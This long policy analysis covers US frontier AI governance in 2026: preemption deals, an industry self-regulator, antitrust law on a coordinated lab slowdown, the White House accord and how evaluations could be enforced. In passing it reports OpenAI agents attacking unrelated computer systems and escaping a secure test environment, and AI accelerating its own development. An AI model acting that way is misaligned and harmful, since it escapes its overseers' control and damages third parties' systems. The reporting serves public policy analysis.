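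Only OpenAI's plan contains a substantial exchange, in which labs would accept federal duties in return for preemption of state law. But OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability. Anthropic goes further and says that obeying the federal rules should not give a lab immunity or even a presumption in its favour. It would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework.

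Some of the duties could still protect the labs from competitors. Hassabis's compulsory test would apply to foreign and open-weight models, so a Chinese developer whose model failed would lose access to the American market. OpenAI wants federal agencies to refuse any frontier system without a recognised safety evaluation. Both rules have a plausible safety purpose, but the established labs would benefit if their competitors found it harder to get tested.

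### An industry regulator under government supervision

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbroking firms. Mark Thomas had worked out a more detailed version in April, in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026).

Firms must belong to FINRA to trade securities for customers, and more than 3,000 do. Their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA and requires most of its directors to be independent of the industry. A small rule change can take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it.

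In Thomas's version, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every frontier lab to join the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. Each lab would have a seat on the forum's board alongside independent directors. If a new model scored above a set level on a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, for example, the lab would have to run further tests before release. If the results were poor, the lab would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the forum could suspend it and impose fines, and the agency could go to court if the forum failed to act.

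In return, the labs would get a direct role in writing the rules, an antitrust exemption for coordinating on safety, and assurance that competitors had to meet the same standards. Compulsory membership also addresses a weakness of Ball's plan, under which a lab that found the standards too expensive could stay out and risk being sued.

The arrangement resembles the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but with a government supervisor and formal powers to punish. Unlike the institute's founders, labs compete with each other, so those on a rule-making board would have a reason to favour rules that are easy for them to meet but hard for their rivals.

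Thomas accepts that industry capture is a danger but argues that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process with public comment would be easier to watch. A supervisor could also watch perhaps a dozen labs more easily than thousands of brokers. But each lab would have far more influence within the organisation than an ordinary broker has in FINRA, so the independent directors and the agency would need technical knowledge of their own.

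Three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a similar proposal, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal.

### Preemption as payment

Thomas also describes a political trade that could produce a federal law. Companies and politicians who want preemption need some votes in Congress from supporters of AI safety, who in turn can't get enforceable federal rules if the industry blocks every bill. Congress can therefore offer the labs preemption in return for accepting safety duties, at no cost to the Treasury.

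Federal preemption of state AI laws would not save the labs much work at first. OpenAI wants the federal law to start from the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, and *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents those states' laws as moving the country towards a common baseline. The labs would benefit mainly because no state could later impose stricter rules on the same risks. The public would lose the option of stricter state rules immediately, while some of the federal duties it received in return might not take effect for years.

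Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology objects to OpenAI's plan mainly because Congress can override state laws as soon as it passes a bill, while CAISI would still have to hire experts and develop tests (*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). There is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, or how far AI has begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI says that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", but a framework can become law long before anyone can carry it out.

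The rule on missed deadlines would make the problem worse. If CAISI were short of staff, more evaluations would run late and more models would go out untested. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier labs to examine, the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to wait for a private auditing industry to develop.

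OpenAI's approach keeps a single agency from deciding which models the public may use, an aim Khan treats as legitimate. But for the worst risks, a duty to be evaluated is worth much less if nobody can act on the result before release, because neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit prevents a disaster.

ARI would allow preemption only under a federal law with compulsory standards set by the government and a clear procedure for restricting or pausing dangerous models. It would also limit preemption to the specific functions Congress took over, in wording almost identical to Anthropic's. The two differ more on who decides what is safe enough. Anthropic would have each lab write and follow its own safety framework, with outside evaluators to criticise it, whereas ARI wants the government to have the final say on the standards.

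Congress could reduce the risk of a gap by delaying preemption until CAISI had begun testing models, and by letting preemption lapse if the testing stopped. The labs would then have a reason to lobby for CAISI's budget. Without these conditions, they would keep their protection even if Congress never funded the duties that justified it.

Congress dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from opposite parties, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Khan read the draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI.

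Trump was by then urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, while Anthropic told lawmakers not to override the states without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). That summer the Senate Commerce Committee was also planning to take up a frontier AI bill, but Congress had not yet decided what duties to impose or how far to preempt state law.

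### Do testing rules favour the biggest labs?

Axios reports a fear that mandatory testing would entrench OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through it. Khan compares OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it tried to become a frontier lab.

Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so compliance costs would hardly matter. This is convincing for a newcomer with a similar budget, but less so for a follower that spends much less. A $10 million evaluation would add 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would have tripled the roughly $5 million that DeepSeek reported spending to train V3.

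Some rules could also exclude competitors no matter how much money they had. A rule requiring developers to monitor for dangerous requests would in effect ban open-weight models above the threshold, because their developers can't see what people do with their copies. Ball suggests that open-weight developers could have their own certifiers and standards. That would keep them in the market, but the certifiers would still have to decide what to require in place of monitoring.

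The labs' plans include exemptions meant to protect newcomers. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover a developer only if its models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and it either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small company could therefore enter the market without the tests, even if its cheap model were as dangerous as a leading lab's.

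Hassabis would define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated tests, so the definition would cover a capable model however little it cost. But the required scores would rise as the leading models improved. If the scores rose quickly, a model that needed approval in January might be exempt by July, even though it could still help someone carry out an attack that it could have helped with in January. A regulator could avoid this by tying the threshold to a dangerous ability instead of to the leading models' scores, but more small developers would need approval as that ability became cheaper to reproduce.

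## The 2026 request for an antitrust exemption

In 2026 several frontier labs said they wanted to slow AI development, but only if their rivals slowed down too. An agreement to do so could break American competition law, so AI companies asked for an antitrust exemption. The exemption would have allowed the companies to slow down together without requiring them to, whereas OpenAI's plan had at least paired preemption with federal safety duties.

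### From Anthropic's offer to the defence bill

Anthropic made the first offer in mid-2026, in an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic said that AI had not reached this point but that the world should have the option of a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that Anthropic expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

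Anthropic thought that pausing alone would only change which company was in front. The table uses invented scores to illustrate the problem. Each score rates how well an outcome suits one lab, counting both its profits and everyone's safety.

| | The other lab slows down | The other lab keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab slows down** | 3 | 1 |
| **This lab keeps racing** | 4 | 2 |

Each lab scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 2, although they would each score 3 if both slowed down. An agreement to slow down could fix this if a lab lost more than one point for breaking it, but the labs would need a way to detect and punish cheating.

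By late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for acting now: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He didn't want to halt progress, but he thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger if labs spent it making models safer.

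His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, since it could do so without anyone's permission.

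Amodei warned that some of the coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging". He wanted the US government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). He thought some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

The same day, Altman replied that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also responded favourably. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*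 (Stan, 2026).

AI companies also lobbied Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Earlier in 2026, some senators had tried to add a narrower exemption for AI companies to the annual defence policy bill, which often carries unrelated measures because Congress passes one every year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) revealed the attempt five days after Amodei's essay appeared. No exemption had become law by then.

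### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means the companies lose once the other side proves the agreement existed, whatever their reasons for it.

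Agreements between competitors to limit output are a classic antitrust violation. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, the price rises, and a court won't consider evidence that people were eating too much. A coordinated pause has the same form, because rival labs agree not to develop or release products that customers would buy.

Courts have good reason to be suspicious, since a slowdown could also save the labs money. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and its developer normally replaces it after a year. If the leading labs agree to wait 18 months instead, each spends a third less on training per year, and customers who want a better model can't get one from a competitor.

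The rule has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said it would ordinarily condemn limits on output without further inquiry. It still weighed the justifications for the college sports association's limits on televised football, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some things, but it ruled against the association. Labs would find it harder to qualify for this treatment, since each can build a model without the others' consent.

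The danger also depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe.

A Section 1 case requires an agreement, so there is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop. If the labs sign a contract to stop together, they risk falling under the per se rule. They could instead all hire the same auditor to run the tests and decide when to pause. Felstead finds that easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

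The terms that would keep labs to a pause are also the best evidence against it in court. In the example with two labs, each needed to know that the other would be penalized for cheating. A written promise, regular checks and a penalty would provide that assurance, but they would also prove that competitors had agreed to restrict output.

### The engineers' safety defence

A lab would reply that it slowed down to prevent a disaster. The Supreme Court considered a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public.

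The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not defend themselves by arguing that competition in their profession harmed the public. Under the rule of reason, a company can argue that an agreement helps competition, for example by creating a standard that makes products easier to compare, but not that its industry would be better off with less competition.

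Labs that blame a commercial race for unsafe AI are making nearly the same argument as the engineers, so the ruling threatens them even if they avoid the per se rule. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no dealings with the labs. But people who use a badly designed bridge have usually had no dealings with the engineer either, and the association still lost.

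If Congress ordered developers to pause whenever a model crossed a defined threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because each lab would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. In June, Felstead called this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Amodei moved towards it in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider effort to pace the frontier. If Congress set the speed limits itself, the labs would need an exemption only for any other agreements they wanted to make with each other.

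### A letter, guidance or an exemption

Amodei asked for a "waiver", but American law offers several kinds of protection from antitrust liability, and some protect a company much more than others. The next table includes the pause that Congress could order.

| Legal cover | Who provides it | Effect | Could customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | The department states whether it currently intends to challenge one particular plan | Yes |
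| Agency guidance | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | The agencies explain how they judge a type of cooperation | Yes |
| Exemption | Congress | Antitrust law no longer forbids the conduct described | Not over conduct within its terms |
| Mandate | Congress | Labs must slow down in defined circumstances | Probably not over obeying it |

The Federal Trade Commission can also give a company an advisory opinion, which works much like a business review letter. A letter would suit labs that had a definite plan and wanted to know whether the Justice Department would sue, while general guidance would help labs still working out what they could discuss.

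Neither would stop a lawsuit by customers, who can claim three times their losses, or by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. Quiet encouragement from the White House wouldn't stop one either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of the oil companies' scheme gave the companies no immunity. An American exemption also wouldn't protect labs abroad, and Constantin notes that they have nobody in Europe to ask for a similar waiver.

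Only Congress could grant the labs an exemption, and it would have to decide what to require in return. A bare exemption would let the labs coordinate a slowdown but wouldn't require them to. They might slow down for a month and then resume racing, or coordinate only on the parts of a slowdown that saved them money. Congress could instead protect only plans that an agency had approved and was monitoring, much as it made the Bell System's antitrust immunity for mergers depend on a commission's consent. It could also withdraw the protection from any lab that broke the plan, which would provide the penalty that the labs can't safely write into a contract of their own.

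### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide, and they seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

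The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies made an agreement that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their reading, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work was the confirmation. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

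According to Stan, the plaintiffs also use the waiver request as evidence. They argue that the companies showed they knew their conduct might be illegal by asking for a waiver, and showed intent by going ahead without one. If a court accepted this argument, lawyers would advise labs to keep quiet about future safety talks, though the public would be better off knowing about them.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the labs invented the danger, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if private deals between the most powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept that any lab is free to slow down on its own, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to what they call a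 "shortcut", in which rivals restrain each other and no company has to answer for its own decisions.

The labs say that a company would fall too far behind its competitors if it slowed down alone, but they sometimes pause briefly on their own. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment. This suggests that labs can deal with some emergencies without an agreement. It doesn't disprove their argument, because a pause of a few days to fix a particular fault sets a company back far less than a year of slower progress would.

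The plaintiffs may have the most trouble proving that an agreement exists. Praising a rival's essay isn't a promise to release models more slowly. Altman's clearest commitment was to let in evaluators, which doesn't limit output. Nobody has published a limit on pace or a date. Lehane's statement is more awkward for the companies, because several weeks of joint work could have produced terms, though that work could also have been about testing methods.

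The loss would also be hard to measure. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and the slowdown makes the service worth 5 percent less. They lose $240 million a year, and triple damages come to $720 million. To prove the 5 percent, the plaintiffs would need to show how good the models would have been without the slowdown, and those models don't exist.

The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, which is less than three months old. A judge would normally decide whether the alleged facts could amount to an illegal agreement long before any trial. Even if the plaintiffs lose, this is the kind of suit lawyers had warned the labs about, and a federal agency could not have prevented it by choosing not to object.

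### The moat-digging objection

The Trump administration dismissed the labs' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shield a profitable business from competitors. The suspicion makes sense, but an agreement to slow down would not by itself keep competitors away. If the leading labs halved their pace and China's Moonshot, which is about three months behind them, continued at their old pace, Moonshot would catch up in six months.

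That is why the labs would want more than an agreement among themselves. Once they had slowed down, they would have a strong reason to ask the government to hold back everyone else. They could also ask it to make any standards they had agreed on compulsory. Either step could give them lasting protection. A law that exempted only the talks would not grant that protection, but the talks could lead to it.

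Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request "a ruse". They propose a structure for safety talks for use until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere executive in that position has reasons to prefer a slowdown that protects the company's lead.

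Karpf also doubts that evaluators could police the labs. Amodei had compared evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator such as METR can't fine a lab or revoke its charter. It could still make an agreement easier to verify, but someone else would have to enforce it.

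Supporters of clearer protection say the labs could reduce risk more by working together than by each making small improvements alone. An article in Lawfare suggests they could develop standard safety tests and try to break each other's models, while still competing on what each does best. Federal agencies used to acknowledge that "consumers may benefit from competitor collaborations", and they could issue new guidance on how this applies to AI safety. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into such guidance by June.

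This is a good case for letting labs test together, which doesn't restrict output, but a weaker one for letting them agree in private to limit how fast they develop AI. Felstead, who is sympathetic to a pause, opposes any general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop labs from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts whether competitors that slow down for safety need special protection. Most of those who replied opposed a formal exemption but saw some use in guidance. Several favoured business review letters, and one wanted the agencies to answer requests for them promptly.

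Their reasons varied. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another said industries had long used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors. A third feared that any exemption Congress wrote would soon be out of date, and preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it. That flexibility is less useful to a lab, which could still be in a long agreement when the guidance changes.

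At least one expert accepted that explicit coordination might need an exemption but feared a slippery slope without clear limits. Another rejected the whole approach and argued for regulating AI in advance, saying the major developers had shown that they would not protect the public on their own. The Chamber chose its experts and didn't survey a representative sample, so the balance of their opinions proves little about what experts in general think. The experts' objections to an exemption don't apply to a safety law that binds every lab.

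### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met the leaders of the big AI companies and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight for frontier models: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and supervision by the board. Banks and other large companies already use a similar structure for their financial controls. This oversight can show whether a company follows its own rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules are strict enough.

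The accord creates no legally binding duties, as Kanchwala (2026) explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A company that ignored it would face criticism, perhaps from the president, but no fine or suspension. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of putting the terms into law later. The White House was considering giving them legal force.

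Amodei says that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But he had proposed the evaluators to verify limits on the pace of progress, and the accord does not call for a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord set no limit on output, the companies could sign it with little antitrust risk, but for the same reason it did nothing to solve the problem they had brought to Washington.

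On 3 December the White House added deadlines. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The dates make the accord easier to monitor, because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditors may start a month before there is a common standard, and until then each will have to rely largely on the company's own idea of good practice.

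The companies may have got nothing for signing. The accord gave them no antitrust exemption, liability cap or preemption. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump backed the construction of more data centres at the same time. That helps the labs a great deal, but he had supported data centres well before the accord, and nothing suggests that a company would lose its data centres if it failed an audit.

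The companies may have gained less formal benefits. By agreeing to police themselves, they gave Congress and the White House a reason to delay stricter rules, and they could hope to shape any later rules. They also got to appear beside a president whose administration had blocked foreign users from Anthropic's models in June. These benefits are political favours that a government can withdraw at any time, and they don't depend on how safely a lab behaves.

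AT&T's promises of 1913 also carried no penalties, but the Justice Department could offer the company relief from further lawsuits in return. The labs were also facing an antitrust suit when they signed the accord, but four subscribers had brought it, and the White House had no power to drop it.

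## Which safety, access and security duties could be enforced?

Utility duties worked best when someone outside the company could measure them. New York's commission could see whether the gas company had laid its main to Douglaston, and any household can tell when its power goes out and what it paid last month. To enforce a duty on a lab, a regulator would likewise need something it could observe without relying on the lab's word, and an agreed standard to judge it by. The White House accord will soon let anyone check whether a lab has hired an auditor, but not whether its models are safe.

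### Procedures and results

A safety duty can require a lab to follow a procedure, such as testing a model or reporting an incident, or to achieve a result, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe below a set level. Almost all the duties in the state frontier AI laws are procedural, and the table suggests why legislators preferred that kind. The figures in its last two rows are invented.

| Duty | What an outsider could check | What would stay unknown |
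|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Whether the plan is public and covers the required subjects | Whether the plan would work |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | The time between discovery and report | Incidents the lab missed or chose not to count |
| Hire an outside auditor | The auditor's independence, access and findings | Dangers that nobody has a test for |
| Refuse 99 percent of a secret set of dangerous requests | The refusal rate | What a patient attacker could obtain |
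| Keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 | Nothing conclusive | The chance itself |

California's Senate Bill 53 largely lets labs choose their own procedures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, explains that because AI changes so fast, an early rule could lock in a poor method, while waiting could leave the public exposed. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and has government bodies verify their claims. California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their safety plans must be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

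Enforcement depends most on how specific a duty is. An inspector will struggle to show that a lab broke a promise of "appropriate" testing, but can look up the score if the lab promised to run a named test before each release and to withhold any model that scores above a stated level. Verification also takes people who understand the technology, and the labs hire those people too. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised them, now works at OpenAI.

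A lab can complete a procedure without settling whether its models are safe, much as a California utility can earn its wildfire certificate with a good plan. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered the danger of AI automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. The argument relied on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's size, wording and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. The report would still have satisfied a law that only required a report.

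### Why a risk limit has no agreed measure

Suppose a law allowed each lab a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If the true yearly chance is p, the probability of getting through n years without a catastrophe is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A record without disasters would be weak evidence that labs were meeting the limit. A regulator would need about 30,000 years of disaster-free operation to be 95 percent confident that a lab met it, and five labs would take 6,000 years to accumulate that much combined. Even if each of the five ran a risk a hundred times higher than the law allowed, there would still be a 60 percent chance that none of them had a disaster in the first decade.

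The regulator could instead set a standard for something it can test, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. But a model that meets the standard could still be dangerous. If each attempt to trick a model has a 1 percent chance of success, the model would pass a test that requires 99 percent refusals, yet a person who tries 100 independent tricks would succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time.

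*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November policy paper that names no author or sponsor, argues that AI has "no common measuring stick" and proposes a scale like the one used for nuclear facilities. Federal safety officials sort those facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. The national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the AI scale within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

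Such a scale would make inspection much easier, though it would not measure risk. The biosafety levels it imitates tell a laboratory what equipment and working practices a given germ requires, and an inspector can check that these are in place without calculating the chance of an escape. Assigning a level to an AI model is difficult because the model can become more capable if someone gives it better tools after its release, whereas a germ's dangers are fairly stable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

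The labs' safety policies share a common form. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and lists their shared elements, including capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. But each company writes its own policy, and Brundage and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

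Even with better science, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political choice that an engineer can't make for the public. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts defining the harms and acceptable risks first in its list of ten gaps in regulation.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals from late 2026 that handle the problem differently. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would require models to meet government standards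 and place government evaluators inside the labs. An official could use judgment to block a model without an agreed measure of risk, but a lab that challenged the decision in court would ask what standard its model had failed.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Even an agreed measure is of little use to a regulator who can't see the evidence. Utility commissions required companies to keep their accounts in a standard form so that officials could compare them. Nothing similar exists for AI research, and the best outside examination of a lab so far depended heavily on the lab's cooperation.

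From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and remove anything confidential from the published version.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where a finding depended on redacted material, but readers could not check those findings.

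Outsiders can miss information that appears only in the private version of a risk report. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version and added that a factor above two seemed plausible. One of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

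Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. If rivals learned how to speed up their research, everyone would have less time to make models safe, the outcome Amodei's pacing plan was meant to prevent. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as a reason for them. He also accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed without reading the hidden passages.

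A regulator with legal powers would be better placed than METR because it could demand records that a lab preferred to withhold and read them in confidence, without exposing them to rivals. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic widened METR's access in October, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement at any time. Congress can already subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion that it do so. The drawback of confidential oversight is that the public would have to trust the regulator instead of the lab.

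Access also doesn't remove the uncertainty. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main statistical estimate was 1.9 times. Other reasonable assumptions about test difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

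That range would make a limit on capability growth hard to enforce in court. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require labs to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". If the bound on capabilities were 1.5 times the old pace, the regulator would cite 1.9, the lab would cite 1.1, and a judge would have no good way to choose between them.

A limit on inputs is easier to police, because an inspector can count chips and read an electricity meter. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Computing power is probably the best input to limit, although a fixed limit would weaken as labs learned to train better models on the same chips. The regulator could also require labs to report dates, such as when each new model became available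 to most employees. METR found that date especially useful for Anthropic's models, and a lab could report it without revealing how it had built the model.

### Access to a lab's models

Access duties resemble traditional utility duties more closely. Start-ups build products on the labs' models and pay for each use. Application developers spent more than $37 billion on this in 2025, triple the 2024 total, according to figures in Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. The labs sell applications too, so they compete with their own customers. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a business joining a rival.

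Ramzanali and former FCC chair Wheeler would forbid labs to discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, or to drop a customer for competing with them. The rule comes from railway and telephone law. A cut-off like Windsurf's is as easy to detect as a refusal to license one of Bell's patents. Slower service is harder to detect, but a regulator could send the same requests through a start-up's account and the lab's own application, then compare response times. Ramzanali and Wheeler would also bar labs from using customers' data to build copycat products. A breach of that rule would be much harder to prove, since a lab could say it had the same idea independently.

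Equal pricing is complicated because a lab doesn't pay itself to use its own model. Say it charges every outside developer $10 a month for the model use of a typical customer. A start-up with $3 of other costs must charge at least $13. The lab also has $3 of other costs, but running the model costs it only $4. It can sell its own application for $12, make $5 on each customer and take the start-up's business, while still charging all outsiders the same price. Telephone regulators dealt with this by using an imputation test, which checks whether the company's own product would make money if it paid the outsiders' price. Here it would lose $1 on each customer. The test needs honest accounts of what each part of the lab spends, and the FCC found that difficult with AT&T and Western Electric.

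Separation would remove the temptation by letting a company sell models or applications but not both. To enforce it, a regulator would only need to know who owned what. Sitaraman has argued for this kind of separation, along with the other tools of utility law. But the line between models and applications would be hard to draw. ChatGPT is an application, but OpenAI also learns from its users how to improve the model, and a lab may train a model to work inside its own coding tool.

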